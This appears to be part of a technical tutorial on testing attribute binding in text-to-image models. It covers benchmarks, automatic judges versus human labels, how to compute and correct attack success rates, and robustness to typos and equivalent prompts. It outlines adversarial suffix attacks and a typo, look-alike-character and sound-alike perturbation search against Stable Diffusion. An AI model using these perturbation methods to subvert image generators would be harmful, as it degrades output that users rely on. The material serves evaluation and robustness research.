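Ready-made benchmarks save a tester from writing hundreds of such items, but they score binding in different ways. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) comes closest to the item above. It has 553 prompts written from templates, 100 of which describe two objects in two different colours. The tested model generates four images for each prompt. An object detector looks for both objects, then a program cuts each one out, replaces its background with grey and uses CLIP to choose the colour name that fits best. An image passes only if both objects are present in the right colours.

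The cropping and grey background are essential because CLIP's trouble matching attributes to objects would otherwise affect the test for that same problem. When CLIP classified colours from the whole picture, its agreement with people on two-colour prompts was barely better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement). With the cropping and grey background, kappa reached 0.49.

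In the 2023 test, models did much worse with two colours than with one. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a single coloured object correctly 76% of the time, but two objects in different colours 6% of the time. SDXL scored 85% and 23%. The best model on two colours, DeepFloyd's IF-XL, scored 35%. SDXL included both objects in 74% of images when the prompt gave no colours, so neglect explains only part of its failures on two-colour prompts.

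Colour is the only attribute GenEval tests, and it does so only on the 80 kinds of object in COCO. Its colour check makes mistakes on objects with holes, where the background shows through, and its detector performs poorly on clip art. The overall score averages six tasks, so a ten-point gain in binding raises it by less than two points. For a study of binding, the two-colour result is therefore more useful to report than the overall score.

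T2I-CompBench covers shape and texture as well as colour. *Enhancing Alignment for Unified Multimodal Models via Semantically-Grounded Supervision* (2026) gives its size as 6,000 prompts, which also test relations and complex scenes. The standard scorer for attributes uses BLIP, an image-text model, to estimate the probability of a "yes" answer for each noun phrase ("a red car?"), then multiplies the probabilities. A picture with a red car and an unrequested blue one can still score well. Some prompts are also hard to judge. Kamath and colleagues cite one, written by a language model, about the flavours of an aged wine.

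Papers that report T2I-CompBench scores don't always use the same scorer. *Enhancing Alignment for Unified Multimodal Models* used a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, with one seed per prompt. *Infinity and Beyond* (2025) kept the official scorer for the extended version, T2I-CompBench++, also with one image per prompt. In *No Concept Left Behind*, Sameti, Mansourian and colleagues (2025) scored FLUX.1-schnell on 200 of the benchmark's prompts in several ways. The model got 0.865 when BLIP answered questions about the pictures and 0.717 when GPT-4o rated how well they matched the prompts. The two scales measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that either scorer is wrong. But if these scores appeared in separate papers, a reader might easily think they came from two different models.

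DPG-Bench uses much longer prompts. According to *FiRe* (2026), it has 1,065 prompts, which GPT-4 expanded into descriptions of several objects with varied attributes and relations. A question-answering model then checks the image for each element of the description. These prompts are closer to how some people write, but each binding error lowers the score less. If a prompt yields 20 questions and the image model swaps two colours, the image still passes 18 of them, or 90%.

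### Newer benchmarks and current models

GenEval's automatic judge is less accurate on images from newer models. Kamath and colleagues had people label the GenEval images of eight models. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the automatic score was within three points of the human score. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the automatic score was 75.4 and the human score was 93.1, a gap of 17.7 points. One likely cause is that the judge's detector was trained on COCO, whose photographs usually show a dining table from above or with people around it. In an image from Bagel, a 2025 model, the detector missed the table and reported a bench. *EPIC* (2026) reports similar disagreements in every GenEval category, including two-colour prompts. There, GPT-5.5 accepted images that GenEval's judge had failed, though GPT-5.5 may itself be too lenient.

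The human labels also showed that the prompts had become too easy. When a language model first added detail to the prompts, people accepted at least 94.8% of the images from each of the four newest models. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) adds GenEval 2 to its evaluation partly because researchers have reused GenEval so heavily that models may have been optimised for it or seen its prompts in training.

GenEval 2, by Kamath and colleagues, has 800 prompts with between 3 and 10 "atoms", meaning objects, attributes, relations or counts. "Three pink pigs" has three. Its scorer, Soft-TIFA, asks a vision-language model one question per atom and records the probability $P(a_i)$ that it gives to the right answer. Two averages over the $N$ atoms serve different purposes:

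$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(a_i), \qquad \text{GM} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(a_i)\right)^{1/N}$$

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates the share of a prompt's parts that come out right. The geometric mean (GM) falls sharply if any part fails. If four parts have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05 of being correct, the AM is 0.73 and the GM is 0.46. The GM does not measure the share of images that are fully correct. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, it was 44.6, while people found every part correct in only 31.0% of images.

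Qwen-Image with expanded prompts got the most whole prompts right in the human study, at 35.8%, and got 85.3% of the individual atoms right. The newest models generally did well on attributes and had the most trouble with counting, spatial relations and verbs. Many of the remaining attribute errors came from prompts that gave different attributes to different objects, so binding was still a weak point. GenEval 2 combines objects and attributes at random, so it doesn't systematically pair a prompt with its swapped version, and a tester has to add that control.

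According to *FiRe*, GenEval++, another successor, puts more weight on difficult attribute binding and on prompts with many conditions. T2I-CompBench++ adds three-dimensional relations and counting to T2I-CompBench. Its validation split has 2,394 prompts in eight categories, three of them for binding, according to *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026).

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tests the newest commercial models on 801 very hard prompts. One prompt is for a compass whose needle points towards the setting sun, and another is for 23 dice that add up to 131. Scoring starts with easy questions, such as whether the picture contains many dice, and a picture that fails any of them scores zero. For the rest, the strict score requires the picture to meet every hard condition, while the relaxed score gives partial credit.

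| Model | Strict score | Relaxed score |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| FLUX.2 pro | 6.3 | 15.0 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 3.5 | 10.3 |

None of the nine skills in GenOlympiad isolates attribute binding, so its scores don't measure binding separately. A model that fails to make dice add up to 131 may still give every object the right colour. Hu and colleagues also drop a task when their program can't locate the evidence in a picture, so each model is scored on a slightly different set of tasks. Anyone who wants a base rate for binding in GPT-Image-2.5 or FLUX.2 will probably have to measure it with prompts like the car and the bench.

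### Why rankings change with the benchmark

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev show how much the choice of test matters. *Diff-Aid* (2026), a paper on improving how models follow prompts, tested the unmodified versions of both. Kamath and colleagues had people label images from both models.

| Test | Source | SD 3.5 Large | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-CompBench | *Diff-Aid* | **0.4980** | 0.4739 |
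| DPG-Bench | *Diff-Aid* | 76.40 | **83.67** |
| GenEval, automatic judge | *Diff-Aid* | **0.72** | 0.68 |
| GenEval, people | Kamath and colleagues | **77.0** | 73.1 |
| GenEval, people, expanded prompts | Kamath and colleagues | 92.8 | **95.3** |
| GenEval 2, whole prompts, people | Kamath and colleagues | 14.3 | **15.3** |
| GenEval 2, whole prompts, people, expanded prompts | Kamath and colleagues | 19.0 | **29.5** |

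Stable Diffusion 3.5 scores higher than FLUX on T2I-CompBench and lower on DPG-Bench. FLUX may handle the long descriptions in DPG-Bench better, but *Diff-Aid* reports only one total for each benchmark. Each total combines attributes with relations and other content, so neither shows which model binds attributes better.

Some of the other reversals are too small to mean much. On GenEval 2 with the original prompts, the two models are one point apart, or about four images in 400. The human GenEval results, on 553 images per model, differ by 3.9 points in one direction and 2.5 in the other, and chance could account for either difference.

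The same test can also give different scores when different researchers run it. With GenEval's automatic judge, *Diff-Aid* reports 0.68 for FLUX.1-dev, while Kamath and colleagues report 62.9 out of 100. Sampling settings are one possible reason. *Diff-Aid* used 28 steps and a guidance scale of 3.5 for FLUX and 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, and a tester who wants to compare results with it needs to match those settings.

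Prompt expansion has a larger effect. On GenEval 2, it raised FLUX.1-dev's score by 14.2 points and Stable Diffusion 3.5's by only 4.7. Hu and colleagues found that having the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts raised GPT-Image-2.5's strict score from 14.9 to 33.0, which would put it above Nano Banana Pro. Kamath and colleagues judge the image against the original prompt, even when the model received an expanded one. A tester should do the same, and use the same expansion setting for the base measurement and the attack.

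## Judging images and computing the attack success rate

After measuring how often a model draws "a red car and a blue bench" correctly, a tester can run the attack, and someone has to judge what each new picture shows. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that meet a stated success criterion. Two teams can run the same attack on the same model and publish very different rates because their judges or counting rules differ. Rates for evading safety filters cannot be compared with rates for changed objects or colours because they measure different outcomes.

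### Three verdicts on a picture

Shahgir and colleagues compare each image with the original prompt, which they call the input text, and with the target text, which in the backpack attack asks for a cabin instead. An image scores +1 if it matches only the target text, −1 if it matches only the input text, and 0 if it matches both or neither.

| Picture | Fits the input? | Fits the target? | Verdict | Targeted attack | Untargeted attack |
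|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | yes | no | −1 | fails | fails |
| Cabin | no | yes | +1 | succeeds | succeeds |
| People, no backpack or cabin | no | no | 0 | fails | succeeds |
| Backpack and cabin | yes | yes | 0 | fails | depends on whether an extra object counts |

Only +1 counts as a success, so a two-way score combines −1 and 0 and hides how often a suffix removes the object the user asked for. For example, one suffix might produce 20 cabins, 75 backpacks and 5 pictures of neither, while another produces 20 cabins, 10 backpacks and 70 pictures of neither. Both have a targeted success rate of 20%, but the second removes the user's backpack far more often.

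The verdict 0 also merges two outcomes: the image matches both texts, or it matches neither. Shahgir and colleagues gave their human raters a separate checkbox for each text, so the raw answers did distinguish the two, and keeping that distinction takes no extra work. It matters for colours. Shahariar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Parts of Speech*, applied the same kind of suffix attack to adjectives and other words, and some attempts to turn a white swan black produced a swan that was both colours, which they call content fusion. One rater might tick both boxes for such a swan and another might tick neither, so the instructions should specify in advance how to rate it.

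If the target is the swapped prompt, "a blue car and a red bench", then "neither" covers both a picture with two red objects and one with no bench. These cases can be distinguished with the four questions used to measure binding before the attack. A picture can also fit neither text because of an error the model makes without an attack. When Shahariar and colleagues attacked number words, most pictures fitted neither text, but Stable Diffusion often draws the wrong number of animals anyway.

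### How the early judges compared with people

Shahgir and colleagues had three volunteers label 200 randomly chosen pictures and took the majority label as the truth. Agreement between pairs of volunteers, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.66 to 0.78, so they disagreed about some pictures. The researchers then tested four automatic judges. Two vision-language models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, classified each picture as matching a caption or not. Two versions of CLIP scored the similarity between the picture and each text, and the researchers used a cutoff to turn the scores into verdicts.

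| Judge | Accuracy, three verdicts | Accuracy, success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| CLIP | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| CLIP-336 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The figures on the right are higher only because confusing −1 with 0 no longer counts as an error. CLIP's 0.70 is still poor. A judge that always answered "failure" would be right about 75% of the time if about a quarter of the 200 pictures showed the target, which would be in line with the overall attack success rate of 26.4%. The researchers also helped CLIP by choosing the cutoff that gave it the best F1 score, a measure that balances false alarms against misses.

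Shahgir and colleagues used InstructBLIP for the rest of their work. Its accuracy of 0.86 means that 14% of its verdicts on the sample were wrong, but doesn't show in which direction. The judge's figure for the share of successful pictures could have been anywhere from 14 points too high, if every error was a false success, to 14 points too low, if every error was a missed success.

Shahariar and colleagues kept CLIP as the judge for 21,000 pictures, using the difference between its scores for the two texts. They show that the resulting success rates correlate at 0.99 with human ratings across six kinds of word. But the correlation could be this high even if CLIP missed a share of the successes in each category. Averaged over the six, the success rate was about 28% by CLIP's scores and about 37% by human ratings. People checked only 90 pairs, so chance may explain part of that gap.

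### Current judges and colour binding

Those four judges are now old, and evidence about methods that ask newer models about colours is more useful. CLIP similarity is still a bad choice. *Color Bind* (Shomer Chai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows a picture of a hat and a backpack, one teal and one pale almond, for which CLIP gives the higher score to the text with the colours swapped. VQAScore, which asks a vision-language model one question containing the whole prompt, has the same problem. Two examples aren't enough to tell how often this happens, but a judge of binding should never make this mistake.

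Shomer Chai and colleagues measure the colour directly instead. A segmentation model outlines each object, and a program groups the object's colours into clusters. The object's colour counts as correct if the nearest cluster is within a distance of 10 from the requested colour in CIELAB, a colour space designed to match perceived differences. On pairs of clearly different colours, Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.26. When the researchers accepted either of the prompt's two colours on either object, the score rose to 0.50, so a judge that ignores which object has which colour could nearly double the model's apparent accuracy. However, a small patch of the right colour might be enough to pass an object that is mostly the wrong colour, such as the two-coloured swan.

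Asking about one object at a time also matches human judgement better than CLIP does. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve automatic scores with human scores on 2,400 pictures. For colour, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.28 for CLIP, 0.68 for VQAScore and 0.77 for DA Score, which asks about each object and its attribute separately. For shape, DA Score's correlation was only 0.46, so a judge that is reliable on colour may not be reliable on other attributes. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 and methods from the same period, and newer generators' mistakes may be harder to spot.

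Kamath and colleagues tested judges on newer pictures and reported the AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct picture above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Soft-TIFA, their method of asking about each part of the prompt, reached 94.5% with the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B. VQAScore reached 92.4%, or 91.2% when GPT-4o answered its question. Splitting up the prompt seems to have helped more than using a larger judge. These figures cover counting and relations as well as attributes, so they don't measure accuracy on binding alone.

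A sensibly designed automated judge can still disagree with people. *SANEval*, by Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), finds each object with a detector, crops it out and asks Gemini 2.5 Flash an open question such as "What color is the dress?", so the wording doesn't suggest the answer. On 100 pictures, its colour scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.23, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.41. The correlation for GenEval's judge on the same pictures was 0.07. The four raters agreed well with one another, so careless rating probably doesn't explain these low correlations. Replacing Gemini with Llama 4 lowered the colour scores of all six generators on the simpler prompts by 0.04 to 0.07.

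Current judges may also accept too readily that an image matches a text. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) tested whether vision-language models can tell when a picture supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open, and found that they chose "contradicts" too rarely. The paper tests entailment in general rather than colour binding. If the bias carries over, asking a judge whether the image matches the input text will undercount successful untargeted attacks, while asking whether it matches the target text will overcount successful targeted ones.

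The answer format can help distinguish different failures. *Think, Plan, Paint* (2026) has its judge give a 4 if the object has the right attribute, a 3 if it mostly does, a 2 if the object is there with the wrong attribute, and a 1 if the object is missing. Reporting how many pictures get each grade separates neglect, where the object is missing, from wrong colours, while reporting only an average hides the difference. A grade of 2 doesn't show whether the wrong colour came from the other object, so a test of misbinding needs the judge to name the colour it sees.

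A second judge gives a rough idea of how much a result depends on the first. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* has InternVL3.5-38B answer the same questions as GenEval 2's official judge. Judges can agree on the direction of a difference but not on its size. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared two methods for correcting FLUX.1-schnell when it draws an object in its usual colour instead of the one in the prompt, such as a red stop sign instead of a white one. A human annotator who didn't know which method had produced which picture found that one method destroyed the object in 21.7% of pictures and the other in 13.8%. When a vision-language model judged the methods, the gap was smaller but in the same direction.

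Two models can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them doesn't replace human labels. An easy extra check is to give the judge images that people have confirmed show a red car and a blue bench, and ask whether they show a blue car and a red bench. If the judge often answers yes, it cannot measure binding.

### Counting pictures, suffixes and pairs

After judging each picture, the tester must decide what counts as a successful attack. Shahgir and colleagues generate five pictures for each suffix and count the suffix as successful if at least three match the target. They count each suffix separately, even when several belong to the same pair of texts. Shahariar and colleagues generate seven pictures per suffix and require four matches. They also run the search five times for each pair and count the attack on that pair as successful if any of the five suffixes succeeds.

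If each picture from a suffix has probability $q$ of showing the target, the chance that at least $k$ of $n$ pictures show it is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}q^{j}(1-q)^{n-j}$$

| Chance per picture | At least 3 of 5 | At least 4 of 7 | At least 1 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 3% | 67% |
| 40% | 32% | 29% | 92% |
| 60% | 68% | 71% | 99% |
| 80% | 94% | 97% | over 99.9% |

A majority rule makes weak suffixes look weaker and strong ones look stronger. Requiring three of five images or four of seven gives similar results, but requiring only one would change them a great deal.

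Accepting any one of five suffixes has a similarly large effect. Shahgir and colleagues found that 26.4% of suffixes succeeded against Stable Diffusion 2.1 on their handwritten pairs. If all five attempts on a pair were independent and every pair were equally easy to attack, the share of broken pairs would be

$$1-(1-0.264)^5 \approx 0.78$$

If attempts are independent, the success rate can be at most 78% at this mean rate. It is lower when pairs differ in difficulty, because extra attempts don't help with pairs that always break or never break. None of the ten attacks from "A swan swimming in a lake" to the version with a horse succeeded, while nine of ten succeeded in the opposite direction. The mean is 45%, so the formula predicts a 95% success rate under best-of-five. But any five suffixes from each set of ten would break only the second direction, so the actual rate would be 50%.

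The same adjustment is possible for all 100 pairs. Shahgir and colleagues sorted them into four groups by properties of their texts, and the groups' mean success rates ran from 4.7% to 60%. Applying the formula to each group and averaging gives about 64% instead of 78%. Pairs within a group differ too, so the real figure is probably lower still. A tester who has run ten suffixes on a pair, $s$ of them successful, can estimate the best-of-five rate without assuming equal difficulty:

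$$1-\binom{10-s}{5}\bigg/\binom{10}{5}$$

One success in ten gives 50%, and two give 78%.

Best-of-five scoring could explain much of the difference between the two studies. Shahariar and colleagues report a 65% success rate for nouns on Stable Diffusion 1.5, while Shahgir and colleagues report 21.8% on version 1.4, which has the same text encoder. Converting the 21.8% to best-of-five, group by group, raises it to about 59%. The remaining six points could come from differences in the studies' prompts, judges and suffix lengths (ten tokens against five).

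The rate per suffix measures how reliably one run of the search works, and best-of-five measures how many prompts an attacker with five tries can break. Unlike conditional attack success, both include items that the model drew incorrectly before the attack. Readers can't convert a published rate to a different measure unless the paper reports the number of pictures, the number required for a success and the number of suffixes tried per pair.

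### Correcting the rate for the judge's errors

A judge's errors bias the rate, but human labels on a sample make it possible to estimate the bias and remove it. The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity, $s_e$, is the share of true successes that the judge accepts, and specificity, $s_p$, is the share of true failures that it rejects. If the true success rate is $\theta$, the judge will report

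$$p = s_e\,\theta + (1-s_p)(1-\theta)$$

The first term counts the successes it catches and the second counts the failures it lets through. Solving for $\theta$ gives an estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for automatic judges:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+s_p-1}{s_e+s_p-1}$$

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 reports a success rate of 20%. The corrected rate is $0.10/0.75$, or about 13%. Of 1,000 attacks, about 133 really succeed, and the judge accepts 113 of them. It also accepts 87 of the 867 failures, for a total of 200. Because failures are much more common than successes, a false-alarm rate of 10% produces nearly half of the reported successes.

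The corrected figure is less precise than it looks, because sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. If people had labelled 100 true successes and 100 true failures to estimate them, the 95% interval around 13% would run from roughly 6% to 21%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty in the specificity, so labelling more true failures would narrow the interval fastest. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide the labelling between successes and failures that narrows the interval.

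Suffixes for the same pair tend to succeed or fail together, which widens the interval further. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, handles the same problem with a bootstrap that repeatedly draws whole papers at random, redraws the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time, and recomputes the corrected rate. In an attack study, the tester would draw whole pairs of texts instead.

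A weak judge can make the correction useless. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.55, the denominator is 0.15, and a one-point error in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by almost seven points. If the judge reports no successes, the formula returns zero or a negative number regardless of the judge's sensitivity, so it can't show how many successes the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied judges of customer-transaction agents, concludes that only independent human data can help in that case.

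*Catching One in Five* also requires sensitivity and the reported rate to refer to the same unit. Attack studies can easily violate this requirement, since people usually label individual pictures while the rate counts suffixes. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 on single pictures, and its errors are independent. If all five pictures from a suffix show the target, the three-of-five rule accepts the suffix 97% of the time. If only three do, the suffix should always pass, but the rule accepts it 68% of the time. If only two do, the rule still accepts it 20% of the time. The accuracy per suffix therefore depends on how many suffixes are borderline, so people need to label whole sets of five.

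Best-of-five scoring increases false alarms. If the judge's specificity is 0.90 per suffix and its errors are independent, it wrongly counts a pair as broken 41% of the time when none of the five suffixes works. The correction must therefore use the judge's per-pair specificity, which is 0.59.

Finally, the judge may err differently on different pictures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing one set of human labels for several models assumes the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on all of them. The growing gap between GenEval's judge and people makes that a risky assumption for image generators. Attacked pictures also contain more half-finished and blended objects than ordinary ones, so labels from unattacked pictures may not show how often the judge errs on attacked ones.

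A method called PPI++ avoids estimating the two error rates, but it needs human labels on a random sample of the attacks under study. In its simplest form, it takes the human success rate on the sample, adds the judge's rate on all attacks, and subtracts the judge's rate on the sample. If people label 14% of the sample as successes, and the judge labels 21% of the sample and 20% of all attacks as successes, the estimate is 14 + 20 − 21 = 13%.

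## Testing with typos, rewordings and logically equivalent prompts

Someone who wants a red car and a blue bench may, without meaning any harm, type "a rde car and a blue bench" or name the bench before the car. Both changes are easy to test because the tester only has to send prompts, not run a program to search for an adversarial suffix. Reordering the objects doesn't change what the prompt asks for, but a misspelling sometimes does.

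### Typos, look-alike letters and sound-alikes

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested prompts with typing mistakes that people make. Zhang and colleagues call such changes character-level perturbations because they alter characters inside a word and leave the other words unchanged.

The search begins by finding the words that matter most. It deletes each word in turn and measures how much the images change:

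$$I_{w_i} = \mathcal{D}\big(p(x\mid c\setminus w_i)\,\|\,p(x\mid c)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $w_i$ is the deleted word, $p(x\mid c)$ is the distribution of images the prompt produces, and $\mathcal{D}$ measures the difference between two such distributions. In the car prompt, deleting "bench" should change the images a lot, while deleting "a" should barely change them.

The search then picks a random character in the highest-scoring word and alters it. It makes five altered versions, generates images from each, and keeps the version whose images differ most from the original ones. If the difference is still below a set threshold, it moves on to the next word. Three rules govern the alterations:

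- The typo rule deletes, inserts, replaces, swaps or repeats characters, adds a space, or changes the case.
- The glyph rule uses look-alike characters, as in "rêd".
- The phonetic rule uses spellings that sound alike, such as "read" for "red".

Gao and colleagues measured the difference between the images from two wordings of a prompt in two main ways. The first uses CLIP to score every image against the original prompt, then a t-test to compare the scores from the two wordings. The second, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares how similar images are across the two wordings with how similar they are within each wording.

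They attacked Stable Diffusion with 400 prompts, 100 from each of four collections, and tried a few examples on DALL-E 2. The prompts averaged about 9 to 12 words. The table gives the lowest and highest averages across the collections. An edit is a change to one character.

| Rule | Edits, t-test | Success, t-test | Edits, MMD | Success, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | 2.08–2.97 | 76.6–84.3% | 1.75–1.91 | 72.8–84.2% |
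| Glyph | 1.81–2.42 | 76.6–85.4% | 1.15–1.37 | 73.5–84.4% |
| Phonetic | 5.04–5.85 | 75.5–86.2% | 3.62–4.27 | 70.1–80.0% |

The two searches stopped at different thresholds, so the table doesn't show which one is better. Gao and colleagues write that human evaluation gave at least 75%, but that holds only for the t-test.

These rates come from three annotators, who rated how well the images before and after the attack matched the original prompt. An attack succeeded if the rating fell by more than one point. If it rose by more than one point, Gao and colleagues removed the prompt from the total, which inflates the success rate. Suppose that, of 100 prompts, the rating falls by more than one point for 60, rises by more than one point for 20 and changes less for the other 20. The reported rate would be 60 out of 80, or 75%, instead of 60%. The 20 improvements suggest that chance differences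 between images are common, and chance probably explains some of the 60 drops too.

The rates also measure the effect of the worst typo the search could find. When Gao and colleagues made random changes by hand to words that seemed important, many of the images still came out right. An accidental typo is therefore likely to do less damage than the table suggests.

Newer models may be more robust to these changes. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) applied various natural-language perturbations to prompts, and FLUX-1.1-Pro's CLIPScore, a measure of similarity between image and text, fell only from 32.05 to 32.00. In Gao and colleagues' t-test attack, typos in prompts written by ChatGPT lowered a similar score for Stable Diffusion from 27.61 to 23.21. These results are hard to compare because both the models and the perturbations differ. CLIP can also fail to detect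 that colours are on the wrong objects, so a steady CLIPScore is weak evidence that attribute binding was unaffected.

Typos in colour words are the most relevant to binding. Kou, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Character as Pixels*, aimed at changes such as turning a brown dog white by writing "br0wn" with a zero. If that works, the dog has lost its colour, but the white did not come from another object in the prompt. With "a rde car and a blue bench", a white car would also have lost its colour, while a blue car would suggest that the bench's colour had spread to it.

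### Typos that change the request

A typo can turn one word into another real word. If "bench" becomes "beach", a model that draws a car by a blue beach has followed the prompt. *Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding Level Augmentation* (2025) includes several such cases in its misspelled test prompts, with "dog" becoming "doc", "do" and "dag". Gao and colleagues' example of a sound-alike, "a read ball", also contains a real word, although most readers would guess that the writer meant "red".

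*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) adopts a rule from earlier work that forbids edits that turn a word into another English word. "Bench" can become "bnech" but not "beach", and "red" cannot become "read". The paper also lists stricter rules from other studies, such as keeping the first and last letters, using only neighbouring keys, or leaving short words unchanged. The last of these could prevent any test of "red" or "car".

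Typos can greatly change the image a model draws even when they don't create a new word. Abad Rocamora and colleagues looked for edits that moved the encoded prompt as far as possible from the original. With two edits per caption, SDXL drew completely different pictures for two of the five captions shown in the paper.

Replacing whole words is even more likely to change a prompt's meaning. Gao and colleagues tried two standard methods from language research, which changed a white cat to a green cat and a wooden chair to a wooden camera. They left word replacement out of their main tests, partly because even a true synonym may have a second meaning that the model draws instead. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a study in which 56.5% of text attacks changed the meaning of the sentence.

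Some prompts contain deliberate typos that the model should reproduce. *Imag-Eval* (2026) tests models on displaying misspelled text inside the picture, and in 30% of the failures with typos, the model introduced a different spelling mistake. Correcting the spelling would also be an error in these prompts, although correcting an accidental typo such as "rde car" to "red car" would help the user.

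A rewrite that preserves the meaning avoids these difficulties because the same content is correct before and after the change, but the tester still has to check that the meaning is preserved. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) checked its reworded instructions for language-model judges with both a similarity score and human annotators. The score averaged 0.93 across pairs of wordings, and three annotators gave the pairs an average equivalence rating of 76 out of 100. The human check matters more for tests of binding, because "a blue bench and a red car" and "a blue car and a red bench" contain the same words as the original prompt, but only one of them has the same meaning.

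### MetaLogic's equivalent prompts

*MetaLogic* (Shen, Shu and colleagues, 2025) builds a larger test from pairs of logically equivalent prompts. It uses metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering. A programmer who doesn't know the correct value of $\sin(x)$ can still check that a program gives the same answer for $\sin(x)$ and $\sin(\pi - x)$. Similarly, *MetaLogic* generates an image from each prompt in a pair and compares the two images, so it needs no reference image.

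| Law | What the rewrite does | Mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Commutative | Reverses the order: "a cat and a dog" becomes "a dog and a cat" | 54% |
| Associative | Regroups three objects: "both a cat and a dog, along with an apple" becomes "a cat, along with both a dog and an apple" | 73% |
| Distributive | Repeats a shared object in both halves of an "or" sentence | 86% |
| Complement | Adds a double negative | 52% |
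| De Morgan | Divides a negation between two clauses | 59% |

Each law has an AND form, an OR form, and two forms that give horizontal or vertical positions, making 20 categories. Another 40 categories ask for between one and ten cats, dogs, apples or bananas. The 60 templates produced 800 prompt pairs. Shen and colleagues report 1,600 images across FLUX.1-dev and DALL-E 3. A single model would have to generate 1,600 images to cover each prompt once, so it is unclear whether both models generated images for every prompt.

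OR sentences were hard to test because "a cat or a dog" has several correct pictures. Shen and colleagues therefore used alternatives with identical content, as in "a cat and a dog or a dog and a cat". Florence-2, an object detector, then identified and counted the objects in each picture. For position prompts, a program also compared the centres of the objects. Shen and colleagues checked ten flagged pairs per category by hand and found that about 90% were real mismatches. This check doesn't measure how many mismatches the detector missed.

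Overall, 65% of pairs did not match (59% for FLUX.1-dev and 71% for DALL-E 3). AND prompts did better than OR prompts, but the paper's figures vary by section: 45.8% against 65.3% in the results, 46% against 75% in the discussion, and 45% against 62% in the conclusion. Shen and colleagues suspect that the awkward wording of their OR prompts raised the error rate.

They sorted the errors into five types: horizontal misplacement, vertical misplacement, duplicated objects, missing objects, and text written into the picture. They give a rate only for text, which appeared in 8% of cases. Missing and duplicated objects occurred in almost every category.

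MetaLogic doesn't test attribute binding in its usual form, because none of its prompts mentions a colour, texture or shape. The most similar errors involve number and position. A prompt for a cat on the right and a dog on the left assigns each animal a position, and swapping the positions resembles swapping two colours. FLUX.1-dev's mismatch rate was 21% on AND prompts without positions, about 63% with vertical positions and up to 85% with horizontal ones. But these rates include missing and duplicated objects as well as swapped positions.

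On number prompts, about 90% of pairs matched when the prompt asked for one of each object, but often fewer than 30% matched when it asked for seven or more. Pairs with bananas matched less often than those with other objects, perhaps because photographs usually show bananas in bunches. Newer models still make counting errors. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026), these errors were the main reason Gemini 3 Pro Image and FLUX.2 lost points.

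Some of MetaLogic's pairs are poor tests, however. The printed template for numbers pairs "a cat and two dogs" with "two cats and a dog", which are different requests. An example elsewhere in the paper is correct, so the error may be only in the printed table. The De Morgan prompts have a deeper problem, because two correct pictures can differ. "It is not the case that there is no cat and no dog" is true of a picture with a cat, a dog or both. The OR workaround was meant to remove this difficulty.

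Shen and colleagues also report no comparison between two images from the *same* prompt. If a model drew every prompt correctly 88% of the time, regardless of wording, one image would be right and the other wrong in $2 \times 0.88 \times 0.12$, or 21%, of pairs. FLUX.1-dev's mismatch rate on plain AND prompts is also 21%, so ordinary variation between seeds could explain all of it.

### Reordering the car and the bench

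The simplest equivalence test for binding changes "a red car and a blue bench" to "a blue bench and a red car". Both prompts describe one red car and one blue bench. The layout can legitimately change because neither prompt specifies positions, so the tester should compare objects and colours rather than pixels.

In models that use CLIP, the vector for the object named second can also encode the first object's colour. If this causes misbinding, "a red car and a blue bench" should produce more red benches, and "a blue bench and a red car" should produce more blue cars.

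Suppose a tester runs both prompts on the same 64 seeds and gets these results:

| | Reordered prompt right | Reordered prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original prompt right** | 32 | 16 |
| **Original prompt wrong** | 4 | 12 |

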